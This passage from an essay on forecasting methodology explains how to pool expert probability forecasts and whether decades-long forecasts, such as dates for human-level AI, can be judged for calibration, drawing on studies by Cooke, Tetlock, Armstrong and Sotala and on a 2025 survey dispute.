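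That is an improvement only if the extreme forecaster's confidence is justified. For A and B, the rule gives an 80% interval of about 2034 to 2045, even narrower than the one from quantile averaging, because A's curve rises so steeply that she is almost certain the milestone will have arrived by 2045. If one forecaster gives a probability of exactly zero, the pooled probability is also zero, because the rule multiplies the odds together. Adamczewski found the rule unusable on the survey because, at nearly every date, many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. Averaging the researchers' dates also failed, because a few extremely late dates dominated the average. A forecaster who puts more than 10% on "never" also has no 90% date to average.

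### Pools of calibrated forecasters

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of two calibrated forecasts is not calibrated if the forecasts differ and each has nonzero weight.

Averaging calibrated forecasts can produce an underconfident one, because each forecast leaves out what the other forecasters saw. For example, two forecasters start from a 50% chance that an event will happen, then each sees a separate clue and correctly moves to either 70% or 30%. Both are calibrated. When both say 70%, their average is also 70%. But each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together the clues give odds of 49 to 9, and the event happens about 84% of the time. When both say 30%, it happens about 16% of the time.

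*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the result to full probability distributions. The core of the proof uses the cumulative probability each forecaster assigned up to the value that occurred. For a calibrated forecaster, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. The linear pool's cumulative probability is the average of the individual ones, and that average varies less than they do unless they are perfectly correlated. The pool's probabilities therefore cluster towards the middle, which indicates that its distributions are too wide.

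The same tendency is useful when the forecasts going into the pool are too narrow. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this helps explain why linear pools do well in practice. But if the individual forecasts are far too narrow and nearly agree, the pool will be too narrow as well.

Averaging forecasters' quantiles instead of their probabilities reduces the pool's underconfidence but doesn't remove it. Krüger shows that if the individual forecasters correctly predict their own average CRPS, both methods give underconfident pools under mild conditions, though the quantile average is more confident.

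The usual correction for underconfidence is *extremizing*, which moves a pooled probability away from 50%:

$$p^*=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

With $a=2$, a pooled 70% becomes 84%, the right answer for the two forecasters with separate clues. If both had seen the same clue, 70% would already be right and $a$ should be 1. For ten such forecasters, the correct $a$ lies between 1, if they all saw the same clue, and 10, if each saw a different one. Extremizing a whole curve shortens its interval. With $a=2$, the 80% interval for the linear pool of A and B shrinks from 2029 to 2068 down to about 2032 to 2060.

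The formula assumes that forecasters would say 50% if they knew nothing, which is a poor assumption for many AI questions. Suppose two forecasters start from a 10% chance that a milestone arrives by 2035, and each moves to 30% after seeing a separate piece of evidence. Someone who had seen both pieces would say 62%, but extremizing the average of 30% with $a=2$ lowers it to 16%.

Ranjan and Gneiting propose a more flexible correction that can avoid this. It passes the pooled probability through a beta distribution's cumulative curve, whose two parameters determine how far and in which direction each probability moves. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) gives the formula for the date of an event, which is also what a timeline forecast predicts, and notes that the pooler has to estimate the parameters from training data. Weather forecasters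 can use years of past events, but there are no past arrivals of HLMI to use for timeline forecasts.

### Which rule has worked

The theorems apply to calibrated experts. Evidence on how pools of real experts perform is mixed, and two of the best-known results conflict.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, compared the two averages on forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of US economists. The two averages always have the same mean, but the quantile average always has the lower variance. The quantile average also performed better, both where the average of probabilities was underconfident and, more surprisingly, where it was overconfident.

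*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) used 49 studies of expert judgement and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In these studies, 530 experts answered 580 questions from their own fields, on subjects from volcanic eruptions to invasive carp, and their answers were later checked against the true values. Cooke tested whether the true values in each study fell between the pooled percentiles as often as they should. The quantile average failed this test at the 5% significance level in 28 of the 49 studies, and in 15 of those it also failed at the 0.1% level. The equally weighted linear pool failed at the 5% level in only two, about as many as chance would produce if it were perfectly calibrated. Most studies had between 10 and 20 questions, so the test would have missed modest miscalibration.

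The quantile averages failed mainly because the experts were overconfident. When Cooke also tested the experts individually, only 140 (26%) passed at the 5% level. Averaging intervals that are too narrow gives another interval that is too narrow, whereas a linear pool widens when the experts disagree. Quantile averaging also gave worse central estimates. The typical relative error (geometric mean) was 63% for averaged medians and 43% for the linear pool's median.

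Disagreement alone does not predict which rule will fail. Cooke compares two studies in which some of the experts' 90% intervals did not overlap. The quantile average passed comfortably in the study on IQ and earnings. In the oil study, it failed about as badly as in any of the 49 studies, while the linear pool did very well. The two studies differed in where the true values fell relative to the experts' answers, which nobody could have known beforehand.

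The two papers probably conflict because professional economic forecasters repeatedly predict the same few quantities, see the outcomes and work from much the same data, whereas Cooke's experts mostly answered questions they had not practised on. The economists' differences are therefore closer to those between thermometers measuring the same temperature. Neither paper tests this explanation, but AI experts forecasting HLMI resemble Cooke's panels more than they resemble the economists.

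The best rule therefore depends on whether the experts are overprecise and on how much of their evidence they share.

| | Mostly separate evidence | Mostly shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Calibrated experts** | The linear pool is too wide, so average the dates or extremize | Forecasts nearly agree, so the rule hardly matters |
| **Overprecise experts** | The linear pool offsets some or all of the overprecision | Every average is too narrow, so widen it |

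Disagreement between experts can tell us something about their precision before any outcome is known. Whatever year the milestone arrives, the average of A's and B's squared errors will be at least $14^2=196$, the value if it arrives exactly halfway between their medians, 14 years from each. Their stated variances, 16 and 100, imply an average squared error of only 58. One such case could be bad luck, but if pairs of experts regularly disagree by this much relative to their intervals, some of them must be overprecise or have badly placed medians. Narrowing the pool any further would then be a mistake.

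This test can reveal overprecision when experts disagree widely, but it cannot show that they are calibrated when they agree closely, because they may all be wrong.

### Errors that experts share

AI researchers read the same papers, watch the same benchmark results and see each other's forecasts. If the errors in their central dates have standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average of $n$ dates has standard deviation

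$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With $\sigma=15$ years, if experts' errors are uncorrelated, pooling a thousand experts would reduce the typical error to about six months. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts reduce it to 11.1 years and a thousand to 10.6, so adding the last 990 experts reduces it by about half a year. The 0.5 is illustrative, and no published study seems to have measured how strongly AI experts' errors about timelines are correlated. Measuring this directly would take many resolved forecasts.

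The width of a linear pool does not show this, because it responds only to disagreement. Suppose B reads A's forecast and moves her central date from 2060 to 2046 without changing her spread. The variance between the two means drops from 196 to 49, and the pool's standard deviation falls from 16 years to about 10. If A then moves to 2046 as well, the standard deviation falls below 8 years. The narrower pool may be justified if the two exchanged evidence, since each then learned things only the other had known. If they exchanged only their conclusions, they learned much less than the new width suggests.

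The same process can happen through published pools. A researcher who relies on the last survey's median when answering the next one adds little new evidence. Over several rounds, a field could become more confident this way without learning anything, and an outsider would find it hard to tell this from a real convergence of expert opinion.

Shared error also undermines the case for extremizing, which assumes that forecasters agree because separate pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. If they agree because they read the same influential report, extremizing makes an already overconfident pool more overconfident.

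### Giving more weight to better forecasters

One reply is to stop treating all experts alike. In Cooke's *classical model*, experts first answer questions from their own field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each of typically ten or more questions, they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If an expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below her 5th percentiles, 45% between her 5th and 50th, 45% between her 50th and 95th, and 5% above her 95th.

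The analyst then calculates her *statistical accuracy*, roughly the probability that a calibrated expert's results would fit those shares at least as badly. On ten questions, an expert with no misses and five true values on each side of her medians scores 0.55. With two misses at each end she scores 0.10, and with three at each end 0.002. The analyst multiplies this score by her *informativeness*, a measure of how concentrated her distributions are, to get her weight in a linear pool. The weakest experts may get no weight. Informativeness varies much less than accuracy, so an expert can't make up for many misses by stating narrow intervals.

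Across Cooke's 49 studies, the classical model's pool failed the calibration test three times and the equal-weight pool failed twice, but the classical model's pool was about twice as informative. It had the best combined score for calibration and informativeness in 40 studies, compared with five for equal weights and four for quantile averaging. This comparison is biased towards the classical model because it used the same questions to set the weights and to test the result.

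An analyst could apply the method before HLMI arrives by asking AI experts about next year's benchmark scores, chip shipments or training costs, then weighting their HLMI forecasts by how accurate those answers prove. Forecasting tournaments do something similar on a larger scale. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, recommend that organisers with enough resources start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. They also cite work suggesting that the skill of the people in a pool may matter more than the formula that combines their forecasts.

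For AI timelines, weighting experts by their performance assumes that skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. The short-range questions may also favour experts who share the same error. In a year of unusually fast progress, those who expect early dates will tend to do well on questions about benchmarks, chips and costs. Performance weights would then shift the pool towards people who agree with one another, partly because of a single run of luck. It would help to use questions from several years and to include some that fast AI progress barely affects.

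Equal weights are easy to defend when the forecasters have no track record. Krüger shows that they are the best fixed weights if all the forecasters have the same expected score and every pair disagrees by the same amount on average. These conditions are strict, but an analyst who can't tell the experts apart has no obvious reason to weight them unequally.

### Choosing people who make different mistakes

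Another reply is to recruit a more varied panel. Suppose half the panel are AI researchers and half are economists, each with a typical error of 15 years, and that errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. For a large panel, the average correlation is then about 0.3, and the typical error of the average date is 8.2 years. A large panel of researchers alone would have a typical error of 10.6 years, and adding more researchers would barely reduce it.

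Krüger's decomposition supports this, since for a given average score among the members, a pool does better the more they disagree. The condition about the average score matters because someone who picks dates at random would add disagreement, but would usually worsen the average score by more than the disagreement could offset. An organiser can measure disagreement as soon as panellists submit their forecasts, but needs resolved questions to learn whether the newcomers are as accurate as the others and whether their errors differ. For example, economists and AI researchers may give different dates while relying on the same mistaken assumption about computing costs.

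Some methods are meant to identify skilled forecasters before outcomes are known. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe *proxy scoring*, which in its standard form grades each forecaster by the squared distance between their probability and the crowd's. This is useful when the crowd is roughly right, because forecasters close to the crowd will then tend to be close to the truth. But it can't detect an error that the whole crowd shares. If most AI experts place HLMI twenty years too late, the forecasters who make the same mistake will get the best scores, and the few who have the date right will score worse.

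## The doubt that forecasts decades ahead can be assessed at all

Almost no AI forecast made twenty or thirty years ahead has resolved, so neither people who revise their forecasts nor pools of experts have shown that they are calibrated at that range. A sceptic can accept that people who revise tend to do well on questions that close within months, and that a pool usually beats its average member, but still doubt that either fact helps much in predicting when HLMI will arrive.

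### Old predictions of human-level AI

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, so some of their dates have already passed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He used the year given a 50% chance if the predictor named one, the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the median expert's answer for surveys. If a prediction gave a date only for partial or superhuman AI, he kept that date unchanged.

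Gaps of fifty years between experts' predicted dates were common, and in each such pair at least one forecast must be wrong by 25 years or more. Armstrong and Sotala also compared 62 predictions they labelled expert with 33 they labelled non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert predictions. They concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

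That comparison was a mistake. The research group AI Impacts pointed out in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the published spreadsheet has no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning unexplained expert judgement, rather than on a model or an argument. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error, and Armstrong reanalysed the data, comparing four kinds of predictor.

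| Predictors | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecasts now appear to differ, although Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". The table doesn't show which group is more accurate. AGI researchers may expect early dates because they know more, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected early dates.

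One of the original findings still holds in a weaker form. Every group except the last one predicted dates 10 to 25 years ahead more often than other dates. If people in 1970 and people in 2010 both tend to say "about twenty years", their forecasts may depend more on what feels like a reasonable distance than on the state of the technology. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

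None of this measures calibration, since reducing a range to its midpoint discards the predictor's uncertainty. The record was also bound to look bad. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so all fifteen predicted dates that had passed by then were too early, while a prediction of 2090 could not yet have failed. Until human-level AI arrives, the only errors that can appear in such a record are dates that were too early, which will make forecasters as a group look hastier than they may be.

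### Exercises that nobody can mark

Other fields have longer records. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past exercises with forecasts at least ten years ahead to learn how accurate they had been. He concluded it was difficult to learn much of value from them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 said that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but it is not entirely clear what counts as a city, and the two sources found for checking it had no figures for 2000 itself.

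The most serious gap for a study of calibration is that forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can compare their confidence with how often they were right. Muehlhauser also found few simple baselines for comparison, weak incentives for accuracy, and almost no studies designed to show why some forecasts did better than others. Even a sound result might not carry over to forecasts of a different type.

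Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Muehlhauser worked, commissioned a new study with a target of at least 400 long-range forecasts. The study also had problems, because it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations on Earth would have in 1985. The stations already had those antennas in 1972, so the study counted the forecast as wrong by 13 years. It also included forecasts that did not predict when something would happen, such as one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and gave many of these an error of zero.

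Recent AI surveys avoid some of these faults. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave probabilities and had a written definition of the event, so in principle someone can eventually score their forecasts. The definition may still be hard to apply, since someone will have to judge whether machines do "every task" better and more cheaply than people.

### Twenty-five years of bombs and borders

The nearest thing to a proper test comes from political science. Philip Tetlock, who studies expert judgement, wrote with Dan Gardner in 2015 that there was no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years out beyond the very obvious, as Open Philanthropy notes. But he had collected some longer-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997, and the last of them came due in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski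 and colleagues, 2024) reports how they turned out.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers counted 15 of the 47 participants as specialists in nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group as specialists in border disputes. The table gives their Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better.

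| Forecast | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Base rate for every case | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| "No change" for every case | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

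The base-rate row is a demanding benchmark because it uses the share of cases that actually changed, which nobody could have known in advance. Forecasters still beat it at 25 years on both topics. Nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists had no advantage over non-specialists. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a published commentary, suggests that proliferation is so technical that a well-informed outsider will almost certainly miss something important. AI is technical too, so its specialists might have a similar advantage, but this is only an analogy.

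The calibration results are better than a sceptic would expect. Across all three ranges, calibration error was 0.002 or 0.003 for specialists and non-specialists on both topics, a typical gap of about five percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. At 25 years alone, the average forecast was 6 points too high on nuclear weapons and 3 points too low on borders. Some of this success was easy to achieve, because 65% of all the forecasts were zero and most of the events didn't happen.

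Tetlock and colleagues also found that averaging several people's forecasts helped at every range, and most at 25 years. A more elaborate method, designed for forecasters who hold different information, did better than a plain average at 5 and 10 years. The plain average was slightly better at 25 years, perhaps because forecasts at that range differed mainly through random error. If the same is true of AI timelines, that is a reason to be wary of extremizing pooled forecasts, which means moving their probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

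This evidence may not apply to forecasts of HLMI. The researchers chose variables that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years, to give forecasters a "sporting chance". They concede that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history. The specialists' success on nuclear weapons also depends on only three countries, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. HLMI has no base rate, and few people who study AI would call it a variable that changes slowly.

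A question about nuclear war in the same study is a closer parallel, since it concerned a single event with no recent precedent. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the others would have scored better, with 0.73 against the specialists' 0.85. The ranking of the two groups depended on one event, much as the ranking of HLMI forecasters will depend on when HLMI arrives.

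### How accuracy changes with range

The scores in the table get worse as the range lengthens, partly because more cases change over longer periods. Only 2% of the nuclear cases changed within 5 years, so answering "no" to every question would have scored well, but 12% had changed by 25 years. Comparing forecasters' error with the error from predicting the base rate removes most of this effect. On borders, forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth lower at 25. The nuclear specialists' error was still half the base rate's at 25 years.

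Tetlock's 2005 book compared forecasts one or two years ahead with longer ones, mostly three to five years ahead. In the figures Open Philanthropy reproduces, experts' discrimination, their ability to tell which events would happen, fell from 0.027 to 0.021 on the longer forecasts. Their calibration error rose only slightly, from 0.023 to 0.026, and non-experts' fell from 0.024 to 0.020. A forecaster who knows less can stay calibrated by moving her probabilities closer to the base rate. Someone forecasting HLMI can't do this without first deciding which past events resemble it.

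The best-known curve showing how accuracy changes with forecast range comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose tournament forecasters Atanasov and colleagues studied. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer ranges. The curve uses a statistic called AUC, which measures how well forecasts rank the events that happened above those that didn't. Halving all of a forecaster's probabilities wouldn't change her AUC, so the curve doesn't measure calibration.

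A further problem is that scores on questions of the form "will this happen by a certain date?" can improve as the date approaches, even if the forecaster gets no better at predicting. A commenter in the forum discussion *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* gave the example of earthquakes. Suppose a region has a 50% chance of a large earthquake in a given year, with the risk spread evenly, and a forecaster knows only this. At the start of the year she says 50% and expects a Brier score of 0.25. With a month left, she either knows that the earthquake has happened or says about 6%, and her expected score is 0.03. Her score improves only because most of the year has passed.

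Another commenter in the same discussion objects more broadly that the slope of any such accuracy curve depends on which questions the organisers chose. Forecasts that the Sun will exist in ten years would give a high, flat curve, and forecasts of a coin toss in ten years would give a low, flat one.

Suitable questions are especially hard to choose for AI, because the short-range and long-range ones differ in kind. Questions about next year tend to concern a benchmark score or a company's spending, which forecasters can predict by extending an existing series. There is no such series for HLMI, the usual subject of questions about 2050, and it may depend on ideas nobody has had yet. Armstrong and Sotala call this the difference between *grind* and *insight*. People are fairly good at predicting how long a known kind of work will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will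 solve a famous problem. A good score on next year's AI questions may therefore reflect skill at predicting grind and be little evidence of skill on long-range questions.

The cleanest design would be to ask forecasters the same question at several time ranges, as Tetlock did with 5, 10 and 25 years. Public platforms can't yet provide much of this evidence. Metaculus, for example, opened in 2015, so it hasn't been able to score forecasts made much more than a decade ahead.

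Tetlock and colleagues tried to get past the 25-year limit by extrapolation. They fitted the curve

$$B(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/\alpha)^{-\beta}}$$

where $B(t)$ is the Brier score at a range of $t$ years, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control when and how steeply it rises from 0 towards 1. On this curve, nuclear specialists would still beat someone who always says 50% at a range of 100 years, while forecasters of border changes would lose their lead just after 50 years. The fit uses only three ranges, so the later part of the curve depends heavily on the formula. Beating a constant 50% is also a low bar, since saying "no change" every time beat it on both topics at 25 years.

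### Evidence that arrives sooner

Defenders of long-range AI forecasting reply that we can learn something about forecasters' reliability before HLMI arrives. Armstrong and Sotala recommend scoring people on intermediate milestones. Poor scores would be a fair reason to distrust someone's later dates, but good scores would leave the step from the milestones to HLMI untested, as in the earlier example of the fast and slow worlds.

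Accuracy on short-range questions may not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither side changed the other's views much. Scores on the near-term questions have not settled the dispute, because they showed no clear link to participants' long-run beliefs about risk.

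*Conditional questions* are meant to make the missing step explicit by asking what a forecaster would believe about a distant event if a nearer one happened. Tetlock and colleagues give an example about North Korea in 1997. One forecaster gives the state a 20% chance of surviving the next ten years and, if it survives, a 90% chance of becoming a nuclear power. Another gives it a 90% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 20% chance of becoming a nuclear power. Both put the chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007 at 18%, so their answers to an ordinary question about that outcome would be identical. The state survived and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The first forecaster was badly wrong about survival but right about what would follow, while the second was right about survival but badly wrong about nuclear weapons.

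The same method can separate people who agree about HLMI for different reasons. Suppose two forecasters both say 30% by 2045. One believes there is a 50% chance that robots will do general housework by 2032, and puts HLMI at 50% if they do and 10% if they don't:

$$0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.1=0.30$$

The other forecaster thinks housework is irrelevant and would say 30% either way. In 2032 the first forecaster has to move to 50% or 10%, and anyone can check whether she does. Because she committed in advance, she can't decide afterwards that the result meant something else.

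This tests her prediction about robots and her consistency, but the 50% and the 10% can't be scored until 2045. Shorter links would help, such as how likely a 2033 milestone is if a 2030 one is met, and how likely a 2036 milestone is if the 2033 one is met. Each of these forecasts would resolve within a few years, but forecasters would still have to wait to score the last link, from the final milestone to HLMI.

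### Predicting what a panel will say

A third reply is to score people on how well they predict other people's judgements. In *reciprocal scoring*, two skilled groups answer the same question without communicating, and each person tries to predict the other group's median. The organiser can score everyone as soon as both groups have answered, without waiting for the outcome. If a forecaster believes that the other group is competent and is trying to find the truth, her best guess about its answer is her own best guess about the truth, so she has a reason to think hard about a question that may not resolve in her lifetime.

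The incentive depends on that belief. Let $r$ be the probability she reports and $m$ the other group's median, which she doesn't know yet. If the penalty is the squared difference, she expects to lose

$$E[(r-m)^2]=\mathrm{Var}(m)+(r-E[m])^2$$

and she minimises this by reporting $E[m]$, the median she expects. Suppose she thinks HLMI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 but is sure the other group will say 20%. Reporting 40% costs her 0.04, and reporting 20% costs nothing. The rule pays her to keep her disagreement to herself, even if she has good evidence for it. Proxy scoring has the same weakness when a whole crowd is wrong, but here the forecaster knows the target in advance and can aim for it.

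Asking people to predict what a later panel will conclude reduces this problem, because the panellists will have seen what happened in the meantime. It also helps with questions that are hard to define. Muehlhauser describes a version in which named judges decide the result. For example, a Metaculus question asked whether certain companies would have produced fairly convincing evidence for a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Huw Price and Carl Shulman were to settle it, and three physicists would vote if the two disagreed. Open Philanthropy notes that forecasting such a question partly means forecasting the judges' psychology and behaviour.

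A dispute in late 2025 showed how easily people can mistake a forecast of what a panel will think for a forecast of what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would then choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow. When the Institute announced the results, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

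Critics objected that the share of a panel that picks a scenario is not the scenario's probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win the election. To get from the share to a probability, one needs to know how the panel would vote in each case. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability $p$, expects a share $a$ of the panel to choose it if it happens, and a share $b$ to choose it if it doesn't. The share she expects overall is

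$$S=pa+(1-p)b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{S-b}{a-b}$$

If she expects the panel to be unanimous and right, $a=1$ and $b=0$, and a share of 23% means a probability of 23%. If she expects 60% of the panel to recognise rapid progress when it happens and 20% to see it when it hasn't happened, the probability is about 8%. If she expects 60% and zero, it is about 38%. The survey had no questions about $a$ or $b$, so the 23% can't be converted into a probability.

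The critics also pointed out that the slow scenario was not very slow. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less progress had no slower scenario to choose. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covers slower progress, and that listing every possibility would have made the survey too long. The author also defended asking respondents to predict the panel's choices, because this let the Institute reward accurate answers to a question with no clear resolution. By early December 2025 the Institute had changed the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

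The correction fixed the description of the result, but the result is still hard to judge. The same author said some people thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025, while the critic who raised the objection thought that scenario described something close to AGI. If panellists in 2030 read the scenarios this differently, a forecaster could foresee the technology perfectly and still get the shares wrong. The Institute could have asked for the chance that more than half of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. The answers would then have been real probabilities that it could score after 2030, although they would still be forecasts of the panel's opinion.

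## Why stated intervals are too narrow, and whether experience helps

We can't yet check how often intervals for long-range AI forecasts contain the truth, but psychologists have run this check many times on questions with known answers. Participants gave intervals for quantities such as the height of Mount Everest or the share of a university's students who are local, and the intervals were usually much too narrow. Applying this result to AI timelines is an inference, and how safe it is depends on what causes the narrowness. The causes also help explain why practice improves calibration in some settings and not in others.

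### How often the intervals miss

In a study first reported in 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for 98% intervals, which should miss the true value 2% of the time. Yaniv and Foster (1997) recount in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that 42% of them missed. Alpert and Raiffa also report, in a passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), that only about a third of the 50% intervals contained the true value.

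Later studies found similar results. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that 90% intervals typically contain the truth about half the time, with hit rates usually between 30% and 60%. In the experiment behind *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, 90% intervals contained the truth only 30% to 34% of the time on average.

Some psychologists think people may appear overconfident because researchers favour tricky questions, on which usually reliable knowledge points to the wrong answer. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* notes that overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when researchers sample questions at random from a natural environment. Soll and colleagues sampled their questions at random for this reason and people were still overprecise, so tricky questions explain at most part of the overprecision.

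### Experts and novices

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether experts know the limits of their knowledge better than novices do. They gave the same 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Half the questions concerned the university and half the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. This design prevents differences in age or education from being mistaken for effects of expertise.

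On questions that asked for a percentage, the experts' 90% intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts knew more, since the midpoints of their intervals were closer to the truth, but their intervals were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled. If a forecaster halves both her typical error and the width of her intervals, her forecasts become more informative, but her intervals contain the truth just as often as before.

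Experts did better than novices on questions that asked for a quantity, such as a number of students. Their hit rate was 43%, against 36% for novices, and their intervals were no narrower. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the IT figures were so large that students struggled to set wide enough intervals. The true values averaged more than 27 billion on the IT questions and about 12,000 on the university ones.

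Another 136 students then guessed how the two groups had done on the percentage questions. They expected a hit rate of 48% for novices, which was close, and 75% for experts, which was far too high. Readers of AI forecasts may make the same mistake by trusting the width of an expert's interval because they have good reason to trust its centre.

These participants knew about their subjects but did not make such estimates for a living. McKenzie and colleagues also review studies of people who did. Professionals who forecast exchange rates a day or a week ahead had no better hit rates than well-informed novices, and both groups' 90% intervals contained the actual rate between 40% and 56% of the time. Auditors estimating account balances did much better, with a hit rate of 93% for 98% intervals, but the researchers had first given them detailed training in subjective probability. The study had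 no untrained or novice group, so it is unclear how much of the auditors' accuracy came from experience.

### Too few examples to judge the spread

One possible cause of narrow intervals is that people judge how much a quantity varies from the few examples they can bring to mind. *The samplr package*, a paper on software for modelling judgement, adopts Juslin, Winman and Hansson's account, in which a person draws a fixed number of mental samples and builds an interval from them.

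A handful of examples tends to understate the spread, even if the person recalls them without bias. Suppose someone has seen four projects of a certain kind and wants a 90% interval for how long the next one will take. Durations for this kind of project are normally distributed. She calculates the average and standard deviation of the four durations, without correcting for the small sample, and treats both as the true values. Her interval is the average plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations, which would be correct if both values were exact. Because they are only estimates, the interval covers the next project only about 71% of the time.

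She makes two mistakes. The average of four durations is somewhat off, which alone would lower her coverage to 86%. Four durations also lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, and may happen to fall close together, which alone would lower it to 75%. For $n$ independent draws, the coverage is

$$P\left(|t_{n-1}|<1.645\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n+1}}\right)$$

where $t_{n-1}$ follows Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. This gives 48% for two draws, 71% for four, 83% for ten and 87% for twenty. With four draws, she would have to make her interval about 1.85 times as wide to reach 90%.

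Experience can therefore produce overprecision. Before she had seen any projects, she might have admitted that she had no idea how long one would take. After seeing four outcomes, she has a definite interval and trusts it too much. Further outcomes help if they are independent, but those from a single period often are not. Suppose she sees ten outcomes from one period, and half of the total variance comes from conditions that all projects in a period share. She can't learn from her sample how much those conditions change between periods, so her 90% interval covers an outcome from a different period only about 60% of the time. The one-half is illustrative, but someone who has followed AI only through a few years of heavy investment may be in a similar position.

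*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* reports that people are strongly overconfident about intervals they produce themselves, yet fairly well calibrated when they judge how likely a given interval is to contain the truth. The sampling account also explains this difference. If 60% of the examples a person could recall fall in a given range, then on average 60% of the few she does recall will fall there too. A small sample makes that judgement noisy but does not bias it towards overconfidence.

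The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked some respondents to give years for set probabilities, which is closer to producing an interval, and others to give probabilities for set numbers of years, which is closer to judging one. If the sampling account is right, the respondents who gave probabilities should be less overprecise, though only resolved forecasts could confirm this.

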